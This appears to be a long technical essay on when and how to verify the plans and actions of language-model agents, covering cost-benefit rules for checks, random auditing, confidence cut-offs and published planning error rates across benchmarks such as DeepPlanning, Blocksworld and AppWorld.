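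They also add a third option, declining to act. A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is out of date, and the verifier is right 90% of the time. An address that the verifier confirms still has about a 1.2% chance of being wrong. If a lost parcel costs more than about 82 times as much as declining to send it, the agent should decline whatever the result, so there is no reason to run the check.

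The 2023 GPT-4 judge had this weakness to an extreme degree. Of the 92 final plans it approved, 38 (41%) were invalid, only slightly below the 45% chance that a plan was invalid before the verdict. An agent should therefore have acted on the judge's approval only if a wrong plan would do less than about 2.4 times as much harm as doing nothing.

Wang and colleagues tested their approach in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools. Harmful actions got through 67% of the time when the agent always proceeded and 24% when it verified everything. With selective checks and the option to decline, none got through, and verification used 38% fewer resources than checking everything. The selective system was safer partly because it let fewer actions proceed, 44% compared with 63% for the system that always verified.

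Builders can also choose between levels of checking. Under the rule in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), they move up a level only if the benefit of catching more errors outweighs the downsides of the extra checking. In Althoubi's shell-command program, for example, the basic tests catch half the errors and reject no valid commands, while the full set catches 95.8% of errors but rejects 10% of valid commands. If 1% of commands are invalid and the extra running time is negligible, the full set is better only when an uncaught invalid command does more than about 22 times as much harm as a false rejection.

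A verifier that uses few resources can also decide when to call one that uses more. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) considers a first check that scores each output from 0 to 1. If the score is an accurate probability that the output is correct, the best policy has two thresholds. The system accepts outputs that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the second, more resource-intensive check. This saves little if most scores are near the middle. In experiments on mathematics and puzzles, a version of this policy was about as reliable as running the second check every time, and it used far fewer resources.

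### Verifying a random fraction

Builders who stop checking a system's outputs can no longer measure how often it is wrong. If a model update doubles the error rate, they may keep using the old value of p. Samani and Atkeson therefore recommend checking a random sample of outputs even when errors seem rare. For the same reason, Kiyani and colleagues' system occasionally runs the more resource-intensive check on an output even when the score from the lighter check would have been enough for a decision.

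Checking the outputs that look doubtful can catch more errors than checking at random, but it can catch fewer when agents tend to make the same mistake. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) compares the two methods in a mathematical model of nine agents that vote on a yes-or-no question. In 10% of cases, a shared problem such as flawed evidence misleads the agents. When each agent is wrong 80% of the time in those cases, checking close votes leaves 7.93% of the final answers wrong, compared with 9.06% for the same number of random checks. When each agent is wrong 90% of the time, checking close votes does worse than random checking, at 9.98% against 9.41%, because the agents agree so strongly on the wrong answer that the vote is rarely close. Ranking the checks by how much error each should remove did better than either method,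 at 6.73%, but calculating that ranking requires knowing how the agents fail.

Random checks can also give an upper bound on the overall error rate. If 1% of outputs were wrong, 300 randomly chosen outputs would all pass an exact check only about 5% of the time, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05. A builder who sees 300 passes can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, whether the system produced a thousand outputs or a million. The calculation assumes a stable error rate and a sample size fixed in advance, so it doesn't hold if the builder keeps looking at the results and stops when they look good.

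Khosravi and Huo developed a method for continuous monitoring. The system releases an answer only if the model's confidence passes a cut-off. The operator chooses α, the largest acceptable share of wrong answers among those released, and the method must identify which cut-offs keep the share at or below α.

For each candidate cut-off, the method keeps a score that starts at 1. Each answer that passes the cut-off multiplies the score by 1 − λX, where X is −α if the answer is right and 1 − α if it is wrong, and λ sets the step size. Right answers raise the score and wrong ones lower it. If the true error rate is α or higher, the score cannot rise on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The method therefore treats a score of 1/δ or more as evidence that the cut-off is safe, and uses the most permissive cut-off whose score has reached 1/δ.

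To verify less, the system can check each answer with probability π. It divides X by π for the answers it checks and leaves the score unchanged for the others. The average change stays the same, so the guarantee still holds, but the evidence can take up to 1/π times as long to accumulate. Khosravi and Huo tested this on mathematics problems with α = 40%, in 20 runs of 2,000 rounds each.

| Share of rounds checked | Checks | Rounds to first safe cut-off | Answers released | Wrong among released | Runs that crossed the bound |
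|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 70 | 92.8% | 30.7% | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 138 | 86.1% | 29.1% | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 405 | 312 | 70.6% | 24.7% | 6 of 20 |
| 10% | 199 | 705 | 46.7% | 17.8% | 6 of 20 |

With 10% of rounds checked, the final error rate was well within the limit. Checking less did not improve the answers, though. The system took ten times as long to find a safe cut-off and released only about half as many answers, mostly ones in which the model was more confident. More runs also exceeded the limit at some point, which a good final average can hide. Twenty runs are too few to say precisely how much worse this is.

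The system can run these checks after it releases an answer, so they need not slow it down, but they then do not stop a particular wrong answer. The limit applies to how often errors occur, regardless of how serious each one is. This approach suits an agent that makes many small, reversible decisions, but not one that could cause a disaster with a single mistake. The main guarantee also assumes an exact verifier. With a model judge, it would limit only the share of answers that the judge marks wrong.

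Predictions of a partner's moves could suit this kind of monitoring particularly well. An agent that can see its partner's next move could check every prediction with almost no extra work. It could then act on a prediction only when its confidence is at a level that has proved reliable with that partner, and otherwise choose an action that works whatever the partner does.

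## How often current models' plans are wrong

The share of wrong plans depends heavily on the task, even for a single model. In early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved all 96 problems in two puzzle domains, but only 35% of its travel itineraries met every requirement. The strongest models of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, probably make fewer of the same mistakes, but a good score on one kind of task would still be a poor guide to how they do on another.

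### Travel, shopping and tool use

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 travel tasks and 120 shopping tasks for agents that look up facts in a database. The travel agent must produce a minute-by-minute itinerary with transport, hotels, meals and costs. The shopping agent fills a basket with products and coupons that together meet the request at the lowest price. A language model converts each itinerary into a fixed format, and programs then score the itineraries and baskets. An itinerary is correct only if it passes 21 feasibility checks and meets every personal requirement in the request.

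*HGM-Dual* (Paul, Quan et al., October 2026) reports newer scores on these tasks for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. With a minimal prompt and the standard tools, it got 25% of itineraries and 51% of baskets right. The researchers then had a second model, GPT-5.4, repeatedly rewrite the agent's instructions, tools and workflow, and kept the versions that did best. The final agents got 64% of itineraries and 67% of baskets right. On 60 travel tasks not used in the tuning, the share of faulty itineraries fell from 73% to 35%.

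Much of the original error rate therefore came from the software around the model. The tuned agent's results don't show that verifiers are unnecessary, because the rewriting could add a verifier to the agent. Even after thousands of trial plans, about a third of the agent's output was wrong.

The original January 2026 results cover larger models. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, got 35.0% of itineraries and 54.2% of baskets right, while Claude Opus 4.5 got 22.7% and 45.0%. Most faulty itineraries were probably near misses, since GPT-5.2 earned 88.5% of the available marks for feasibility, but one closed museum or overspent budget is enough to spoil a trip.

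Accuracy depended heavily on reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 got 0.4% of itineraries and 8.6% of baskets right. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) found a related limit on planning that a model does internally. GPT-5.4 reached a planning depth of 5, or 7 after seeing examples, and every model failed as the depth increased. A builder who leaves out the verifier to save time may also be tempted to turn off reasoning, which would leave far more errors to catch.

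*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of work, with 4,209 cases in 22 domains. GPT-5 wrote a correct complete plan in 74.5% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 71.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 64.1%. GPT-5's most common fault was breaking a stated constraint, which it did in 16.4% of its plans. These figures are less certain than those from *DeepPlanning* because a model judged the plans.

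Sun and colleagues also added irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones. GPT-5's success rate on complete plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4% on the affected tasks. An agent that performs well in a demonstration with five tools could do much worse once a company connects it to fifty.

### Puzzles with formal rules

Recent models do far better when the task description contains all the rules and facts. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (April 2026), Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld tasks with up to 220 towers. Each tower was five to eight blocks high and contained one block that the model had to dig out and add to a new tower. Gemini 3 Pro solved about 58% of the tasks, including some with more than 100 blocks to dig out. A preview version of the same model got only 0.7% of the *DeepPlanning* itineraries right.

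As the tasks grew, Gemini 3 Pro entered what Bohnet and colleagues call a "zone of instability", where it solved some very large tasks and failed others, with no sharp limit at which it stopped working. A builder who gets valid plans for three large tasks may therefore still see the model fail on others of similar size.

Fan, Xu and colleagues reported GPT-5.2's perfect score in *SafeGen-LLM* (February 2026). They gave the model 48 problems in Blocksworld and 48 in Grippers, where a robot with two grippers carries objects between rooms. They chose problems that would strain classical planners, the specialised search programs that predate language models. With a limit of 300 seconds per problem, one such planner solved 22 problems in Blocksworld and 31 in Grippers, and another solved 13 and 7.

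Solving all 96 problems is strong evidence of skill, but a model with a 3% error rate would still solve 96 independent problems without a mistake about 5% of the time. Smaller models, which builders often choose for speed, can be much weaker. Fan and colleagues tested GPT-5 Nano on problems with added safety rules, such as never overloading a ferry. The model solved 94% of the Grippers problems, but only 18% of those in Blocksworld and 20% of those in the ferry domain.

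*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, November 2025) is the broadest comparison of language models with a classical planner. It used 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from an international planning competition. Because the tasks were new, the models probably had not seen the answers in training. Each model received the formal rules, the task, a list of common pitfalls and two worked examples from other domains. It had one attempt and no tools, and the plan validator VAL checked its plan.

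GPT-5 solved 205 tasks. LAMA, a strong classical planner, solved 204 with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. DeepSeek R1 solved 157 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 155.

| Domain | Largest task | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled names | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 477 blocks | 21 | 12 | 28 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 284 children | 38 | 33 | 18 |
| Floortile (painting a floor) | 899 tiles | 10 | 3 | 10 |
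| Miconic (running a lift) | 470 passengers | 35 | 28 | 45 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 29 rovers | 14 | 10 | 34 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 78 boxes | 15 | 7 | 21 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 474 spanners | 45 | 38 | 15 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 49 vehicles | 27 | 21 | 33 |
| All 360 tasks | | 205 | 152 | 204 |

The totals are nearly equal, but the results differ widely between domains. GPT-5 solved every Spanner task, while LAMA solved a third of them. In Rovers, LAMA solved more than twice as many tasks as GPT-5. GPT-5's overall error rate was 43%. In 2023, GPT-4's first plans were wrong 60% of the time on small Blocksworld problems, which were much easier than the tasks GPT-5 was given.

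### Silent failure

GPT-5 is less safe than LAMA to connect to a robot without a verifier, even though their scores are nearly equal. LAMA is sound, so any plan it returns is valid. It returned no plan for the 156 tasks it failed, and on those the robot would stand still and wait for help. GPT-5 answered every task, and 155 of its answers were wrong. Without a verifier, the robot would try to carry out the faulty plans, and the builder would learn of a fault only when something went wrong.

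VAL removes this difference, because a rejected plan is a known failure. It also lets a builder run both programs and keep any plan that passes. Counting the better program's solved tasks in each domain, plus three Floortile tasks that only GPT-5 solved, gives at least 257 out of 360, well above what either program solved alone.

### When names carry no meaning

For the "scrambled names" column, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the rules, such as the action name "unstack", with a random string. Each action's preconditions and effects stayed the same. LAMA's results did not change, because it does not use the names' meanings. GPT-5 fell from 205 tasks to 152, and DeepSeek R1 from 157 to 93. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only slightly, from 155 to 146, and improved in Blocksworld.

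Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually scrambled the names in 40 Blocksworld tasks, each solvable in at most ten moves. They tested Qwen 2.5-72B, which Alibaba released in 2024. With the ordinary names, 67.5% of its plans were valid. The share fell to 47.5% with half the names replaced and to 40% with all of them replaced. The model produced more malformed and illegal actions as more names were replaced, but it never declined a task.

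Deliberately misleading names do more damage than random ones. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a language model to choose such names. The names it chose cut other models' planning performance by more than 70%. Few builders face an opponent who renames their commands, but many have in-house systems full of abbreviations and codes, and they should expect more errors there than on a benchmark written in plain English.

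### Acting one step at a time

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared producing a complete plan with acting one step at a time on the same tasks. They used four older models without extended reasoning: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The best complete-plan setup, GPT-4o told to think step by step, solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (77.5%). The best agent that acted one step at a time, also based on GPT-4o, solved 16 (40%).

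Acting step by step should not have been harder than planning everything in advance, because an agent could have read the task description, worked out a complete plan and then carried it out within its budget of calls. Instead, the agents averaged 5.8 actions per episode and inspected the current state only 0.5 times. Illegal actions ended 84% of the failed episodes.

This weakens the argument that choosing a new action at each step limits the damage from mistakes, because that benefit depends on the agent seeing the result of its last action. Mu and colleagues' Overcooked agent sees that result and chooses from a list of available actions. This design would prevent most of the illegal actions in these tests, so 60% is not a fair estimate of the Overcooked agent's error rate.

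The models that Sun and colleagues tested were better at choosing the next one to three actions than at writing a complete plan. GPT-5 scored 77.4% on those short decisions, compared with 74.5% on complete plans, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 80.1% compared with 71.3%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the first covers a single short decision and a task usually takes many. If an agent gets each decision right 77.4% of the time, independently of the others, and never recovers from an error, it has about an 8% chance of completing a task that takes ten decisions.

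### How errors add up over long plans

If a model gets each step right with probability q, errors are independent, and none are corrected, then the probability that all n steps are right is q<sup>n</sup>. At 99.5% per step, a 100-step plan succeeds about 61% of the time (0.995<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.61).

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
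| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, a model needs about 99.95% accuracy per step, or one error in 2,000 steps. Someone who watches the model take a few dozen correct steps can't tell whether its accuracy is 99% or 99.95%.

If the agent notices and undoes four out of five errors, 99.5% accuracy per step has the same effect as 99.9%, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 61% to 90%.

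Errors also tend to cluster in a few plans, which leaves more plans error-free for a given average accuracy. Suppose a model handles 95% of tasks without mistakes, but misunderstands something in the other 5% and gets a tenth of those steps wrong. Its average accuracy is still 99.5% per step, but it completes about 95% of 100-step plans, instead of the 61% expected if errors were spread evenly.

Each step can also be harder in a longer plan, which makes the formula too optimistic. Gemini 3 Pro's results have this pattern. The model was dependable on smaller Blocksworld tasks and became erratic on larger ones, whereas a constant error rate would have produced a gradual decline from the start. A builder who extrapolates from accuracy on short plans with q<sup>n</sup> would miss that change.

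Plan length alone is a poor measure of difficulty. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that a long Gripper plan repeats a simple pattern, while a short Blocksworld plan can involve goals that interfere with each other. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, models produced several valid plans of more than 500 steps. Even a 50% chance of completing 500 steps without an error requires about 99.86% accuracy per step, so the models were probably very accurate on those tasks.

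### Average success and consistency

An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether it succeeds on the same tasks each time. Zhang and colleagues ran each *DeepPlanning* task four times, and GPT-5.2 averaged 35% on the travel tasks. If it always solves the same 35% of tasks, a builder can find out which ones they are and trust the agent with those. If it instead has a 35% chance on every task, the builder can't trust it with any of them, and it would get all four runs of a task right only 0.35<sup>4</sup> ≈ 1.5% of the time. GPT-5.2 is presumably somewhere between these two cases.

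More generally, let s<sub>i</sub> be the chance of success on task i. The usual score is the average of s<sub>i</sub>, while the share of tasks on which k independent runs all succeed is the average of s<sub>i</sub><sup>k</sup>. A builder needs the second figure to judge whether an agent that succeeded on a task once will succeed on it again. Corrêa and colleagues gave each model one attempt per task, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran each configuration once, so their results measure only the average of s<sub>i</sub>.

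Inconsistency can be useful if there is a verifier. If an agent has a 35% chance of planning any given itinerary correctly, four independent attempts at the same itinerary would include at least one correct plan 82% of the time. But without a check to pick out a correct plan, the extra attempts are worth little, because the agent may carry out any of the four.

### Impossible tasks

Sometimes no valid plan exists, and the right answer is to say so. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten such tasks, made by changing solvable ones slightly. In one, they removed the only truck from the destination city. In another, the goal was a tower in which each block had to rest on another block, in a circle. The models recognised the problem in 32 of 360 episodes, or 8.9%. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 episodes, so a claim that no plan exists deserves attention.

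These were older models, and newer ones appear to do better. Sun and colleagues took 100 tasks and made each impossible in four ways. The table gives the percentage that each model refused.

| Model | Contradictory requirements | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image or video evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 75 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 43 | 65 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 16 | 53 |
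| GPT-4o | 78 | 39 | 30 | 64 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct complete plans more than three times as often as GPT-4o, but refused fewer of the impossible tasks (40% compared with 53%). How often a model recognises an impossible task also depends on the kind of obstacle. GPT-4o recognised only 14 of 90 impossible cases in the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, perhaps because a contradiction in a request is easier to spot than a missing truck that only matters ten steps later.

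A validator can reject every plan the model proposes, but repeated rejection doesn't prove that the task is impossible. The builder therefore needs a limit on attempts and a person or program to take over when the agent reaches that limit.

### Tasks from real work

Benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work difficult, such as vague requests and unfamiliar code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers coding agents the company uses in its own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

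Success also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but 25% of those writing the code that runs finished models for users. Planning errors don't account for all the remaining tasks, since an agent can write faulty code from a sound plan, or a researcher can step in to change direction. Still, the figures come from work that people actually wanted done, and more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks needed human help or failed.

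### Which tasks support "most planning tasks"

Mu and colleagues claim that current models are reliable enough for most planning tasks. This is hard to test because nobody has a representative list of planning tasks. Published error rates range from zero to three-quarters.

| Published | Model | Task | Share wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | GPT-5.4-mini, untuned agent | Travel; shopping | 75%; 49% | Paul and colleagues |
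| October 2026 | GPT-4o | Small formal tasks, complete plan; step by step | 22.5%; 60% | Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues |
| October 2026 | Qwen 2.5-72B | Small Blocksworld tasks, normal names; scrambled | 32.5%; 60% | Debnath and colleagues |
| June 2026 | GPT-5 | Complete plans in 22 domains, scored by a model judge | 25.5% | Sun and colleagues |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Blocksworld with up to 220 towers | About 42% | Bohnet and colleagues |
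| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Blocksworld; Grippers | 0%; 0% | Fan and colleagues |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2, highest reasoning | Travel; shopping | 65%; 46% | Zhang and colleagues |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | Competition tasks, normal names; scrambled | 43%; 58% | Corrêa and colleagues |

The evidence for the claim is strongest on puzzles that state every rule, when a large reasoning model has time to think. There is little evidence for it where an agent must find the relevant facts itself and satisfy many requirements at once. Researchers choose difficult tasks for benchmarks, so these rates probably overstate how often models fail at everyday requests, such as planning an afternoon's errands. The rates may understate failure in systems with hundreds of tools and poor documentation.

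Mu and colleagues' model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, is closer in age to GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5-72B than to GPT-5.2. Those two older models made errors in at least a fifth of quite small tasks. The Overcooked agent may well have done better because it had a list of legal actions, but the published error rates don't show how much better.

The puzzle, travel and shopping tests also involve only one agent, in a world that changes only when the agent acts. Their error rates therefore include illegal moves, missed goals and exceeded budgets, but not plans that fail because a partner did something unexpected.

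## Whether verifiers catch the errors

With error rates this high, a verifier could help, but only if it rejects wrong plans and the agent then does better. Researchers measure how often a verifier accepts wrong plans and rejects correct ones, and they compare the agent's final success with and without it. Even a very accurate verifier adds little to final success if the agent has no better plan to offer after a rejection.

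### Checks by ordinary programs

Althoubi's shell-command checker caught 95.8% of invalid commands and rejected 10% of valid ones. All 198 false rejections came from one test, which compares a command's options (settings such as "-r" that follow the program's name) with the program's help text. In each case, the checker had failed to extract from the help text an option that the program accepted.

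When Althoubi let the most ambiguous options through instead of guessing, false rejections fell to 7% and the checker caught just as many errors. However, the benchmark contained no invalid options of the ambiguous form, so letting them through could not have caused the checker to miss any errors.

Four-fifths of the test commands were also invalid, far more than a working agent would produce. If 10 commands in 1,000 are invalid, a checker with these rates catches nearly all 10 but also blocks about 69 valid commands, so only about one in eight blocked commands is invalid. Althoubi suggests blocking a command only when it fails the syntax or lookup test, and warning the agent about doubtful options.

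An action can also take effect in the wrong place without an error message, which Althoubi calls a silent failure. He tested this with 640 edits to Python files after shifting lines or changing the indentation, as happens to real files after an agent reads them and before its edit arrives. The results depended on how the edit identified the code to change.

| How the edit identifies its target | Applied correctly | Silent failures |
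|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation of the old code | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Closest match to the quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

Closest-match editing applied 98% of the single edits to altered files, but its silent failures rose to 39% for edits that changed several places at once. Althoubi's own method accepts an inexact match only if it is very close and clearly better than the runner-up. It failed silently once in 8,320 trials, but applied only 51% of the single edits to altered files. Having fewer silent failures is worth the lower success rate when the agent can read the file again and resend the edit.

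Althoubi deliberately introduced the errors in these tests. His sample of real model output had 42 commands and 9 edits, all valid, so the rate at which the checks would catch a current agent's own mistakes is unknown. The checks also test only whether an action can take effect as written, so a valid command that deletes the wrong folder passes all of them.

### Model judges on formal plans

Early model judges did poorly. In 2023, a GPT-4 judge accepted 38 of 45 invalid Blocksworld plans. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 and GPT-4o whether plans from the PlanBench tests were valid. GPT-5 was right 99.59% of the time, even with its reasoning effort set to low. GPT-4o was right 80.37% of the time, and it mostly erred by rejecting valid plans.

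Ramani and colleagues also tried a more formal method. The language model translated each plan and its rules into a description for NuSMV, a model checker, which tested whether the plan reached its goal. This method lowered accuracy for both models. The error rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall, and exclude plans on which NuSMV gave no verdict.

| Verifier | Invalid plans accepted | Valid plans refused | No verdict |
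|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.5% | 0.35% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with model checker | 0.7% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o alone | 2.9% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with model checker | 40% | 54% | 35% |

A model checker gives exact answers about the description it receives, but here a language model wrote that description. NuSMV could not process 6.9% of GPT-5's descriptions, and some of the others did not fully match the original plan. A system that rejected every plan without a verdict would reject about 13% of valid plans. The same weakness can affect LLM-Modulo when a language model translates plans for the critics. It does not arise when the plan is already in the validator's language and an expert has checked the rules.

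GPT-5's error rates would make it almost as useful as an exact validator. Suppose that 1% of plans are wrong and that replacing a wrongly refused plan costs as much as five checks. Under the rule p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·R, GPT-5 is then worth using if a wrong plan costs more than about 102 times as much as a check. For an exact validator, the threshold is 100 times.

That conclusion applies to tasks like PlanBench, where the text states every rule. PlanBench had also been public since 2022, so GPT-5 may have been trained on similar plans.

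### Judging work without formal rules

Model judges are much less accurate on long practical tasks. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on pairs of attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, which an agent carries out through a command line. One attempt in each pair had succeeded and the other had failed. When the model gave each attempt a single whole-number score, 27% of the pairs tied.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* uses more of the information in a language model's answer by averaging all the scores the model might give, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. It also repeats the evaluation and combines separate scores for meeting the requirements, producing the right output and avoiding errors. With three criteria, it preferred the successful attempt in 78.3% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

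One pair of attempts shows why errors can be hard to catch. Two agents had to write a faster version of a slow database query that returned the same results. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The other tested its version only on a database it had made itself, and its version was wrong. A judge using a five-point scale gave the two attempts the same score in 88 of 100 trials. The probability-weighted method, with a 20-point scale, ranked the correct attempt higher in 77.

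Better judging produced modest gains in final success. GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one. The chosen attempts succeeded 86.5% of the time, compared with 83.1% for a single attempt. At least one attempt succeeded on 92.1% of tasks, so the verifier achieved just over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, choosing among attempts by three models raised success from 76.1% to 78.2%. Always using the best of the three models would have given 76.8%.

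An older, lighter model improved GPT-5.5's results, which is encouraging. But this kind of verifier chooses the best candidate and cannot reject them all, so on the 7.9% of Terminal-Bench tasks where every attempt had failed, it still had to submit a failed one.

A well-written answer can also score highly when it is wrong. *EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 53 engineering problems, and human experts confirmed whether each solution met the physical and practical constraints. One agent, originally designed for data science, averaged 6.62 out of 10 for modelling and reasoning when it used Gemini 2.5 Flash, but none of its solutions was feasible.

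Zhou and colleagues' system includes a language-model verifier that checks for specific faults, such as altered data, a missing physical law or an objective optimized in the wrong direction. With GPT-4o, the full system produced numerical answers to 35 problems, 34 of them feasible. Feasibility fell sharply without the verifier. Other parts of the system also contributed, but checking for specific faults seems more useful than asking for an overall impression.

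### Looking for reasons an action is wrong

A check can confirm every fact it covers and still miss the one that makes the action wrong. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount and the guest list, then charges someone who had cancelled by message.

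Their method, BlackSwan, runs before any action that would change data:

1. The model states what the proposed action should accomplish.
2. It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, before it gathers any new evidence.
3. The agent looks for evidence using actions that only read data, and marks each suspicion as true, false or deferred.
4. If any suspicion is true, the system blocks the action and the agent writes a replacement. Deferred suspicions do not block it.

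Oh and colleagues tested BlackSwan in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the model Qwen3.5-27B, BlackSwan raised success on the 417 harder tasks from 58.4% without verification to 84.7%. ACCORD, an earlier verifier that looks for evidence that an action's requirements are met, reached 63.5% when Oh and colleagues rebuilt it and 69.8% in its creators' own tests.

They then separated two features of the design, with the model's extended reasoning switched off. The table gives the percentage of harder tasks completed.

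| What the verifier looks for | Written down before testing | Formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| How the action could be wrong | 81.6 | 72.7 |
| What the action needs to be right | 76.0 | 72.6 |

Looking for faults added 5.6 points when the model listed possible faults before checking them, but only 0.1 points when it came up with them during the check. Oh and colleagues think this is because a model that raises and checks concerns at the same time tends to choose ones that look easy to resolve. A written list also forces the model to reach a verdict on every item.

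BlackSwan's verdicts on the last action of each task give a rough idea of its accuracy. It rejected that action in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones, so its verdict was informative, but in about four-fifths of the failed tasks it never rejected the last action. ACCORD rejected the last action slightly less often in failed tasks (1.8%) than in successful ones (4.1%), so its verdict at that point didn't help identify failures. These figures aren't exact error rates, because some rejections in the successful tasks may be why those tasks succeeded.

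BlackSwan also rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD. Many of those rejections may have been unnecessary, though the agent still completed more tasks.

Adding a verifier can make a weak agent worse. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B, ACCORD lowered the success rate on AppWorld's standard tasks from 23.2% to 14.9%, while BlackSwan raised it to 41.7%. These systems use the same model to plan and check, so switching to a smaller model also weakens the verifier.

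### Agents that assess their own progress

An agent that tries out its plan in a simulator has a chance to notice its own mistakes. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with asking for complete plans, giving Claude Haiku 4.5 three minutes for each of 102 Blocksworld problems.

In the simpler arrangement, the model wrote a complete plan and a validator checked it. If the plan was invalid, the model started again with no information about the errors. In the other arrangement, the model took one simulated action at a time, received the new state, and could start over whenever it judged it was making no progress. The simulator rejected illegal actions and confirmed when the plan was complete.

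Step-by-step assessment raised success from 63.7% to 66.7%, a difference of three problems out of 102. Each problem was run only once, so the difference could easily be chance. Step-by-step assessment also used 5.7 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per solved problem.

Both arrangements had an exact check on the finished plan, so the experiment measures only what the model's own assessment added. The simulator's feedback showed whether each action was legal, but not whether the model was getting closer to the goal. The model stopped early on six problems because it judged them unsolvable, but the simpler arrangement solved four of them.

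Göbel and colleagues contrast their simulator's feedback with coding, where a failed test can point to the fault. The simulator gave the same response to a legal move towards a dead end as to a legal move towards the goal.

### Verifiers in cooperating agents

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that add or remove a verifier among cooperating agents. In Agashe and colleagues' Hanabi test with GPT-4-turbo, verification raised the average score from 4.33 to 10.33, and adding a step in which the model interpreted its partner's last move raised it to 13.33.

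The lowest score overstates how well the unverified agents did, because it counts the cards they had placed before losing all three lives. They lost every game this way and the verified agents lost none, so under the rules of Hanabi the verified agents scored 10.33 and the unverified agents scored 0.

The sample is tiny. Agashe and colleagues played three games per agent in a related test, and the averages here are all multiples of one third, which is consistent with three games per version. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain the pattern of losses. If each version played three games and all were equally likely to lose, the chance that the unverified version would take all three losses is 1 in 84. The size of the effect is less certain for current models, because this version of GPT-4-turbo dates from January 2024 and a stronger model might avoid fatal plays without help.

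The verification prompt covered only whether a move followed the rules and whether it would end the game immediately, not what the partner would do. Specially trained programs score about 24, so the verified agents were still losing more than half of the available points through legal moves that did not immediately end the game. These could include wasted hints, discards of cards the team needed and an occasional wrong play.

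Interpreting the partner's move recovered three of those points. Agashe and colleagues did not test that step without verification, so it is unclear whether better reasoning about the partner would also have prevented the fatal plays.

Zhang and colleagues' ProAgent depends on a verifier even in Overcooked, a more forgiving game. Without the Verificator, its success rate fell to 20%. When the model chooses an impossible action, such as filling a dish with soup from an empty pot, the Verificator has it recheck its diagnosis and state the error before it plans again.

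Every new plan includes a new prediction of the teammate's intention, so rejecting an impossible skill can indirectly replace a bad prediction. But if the prediction is wrong and the agent's own skill is possible, nothing triggers a rejection by the Verificator.

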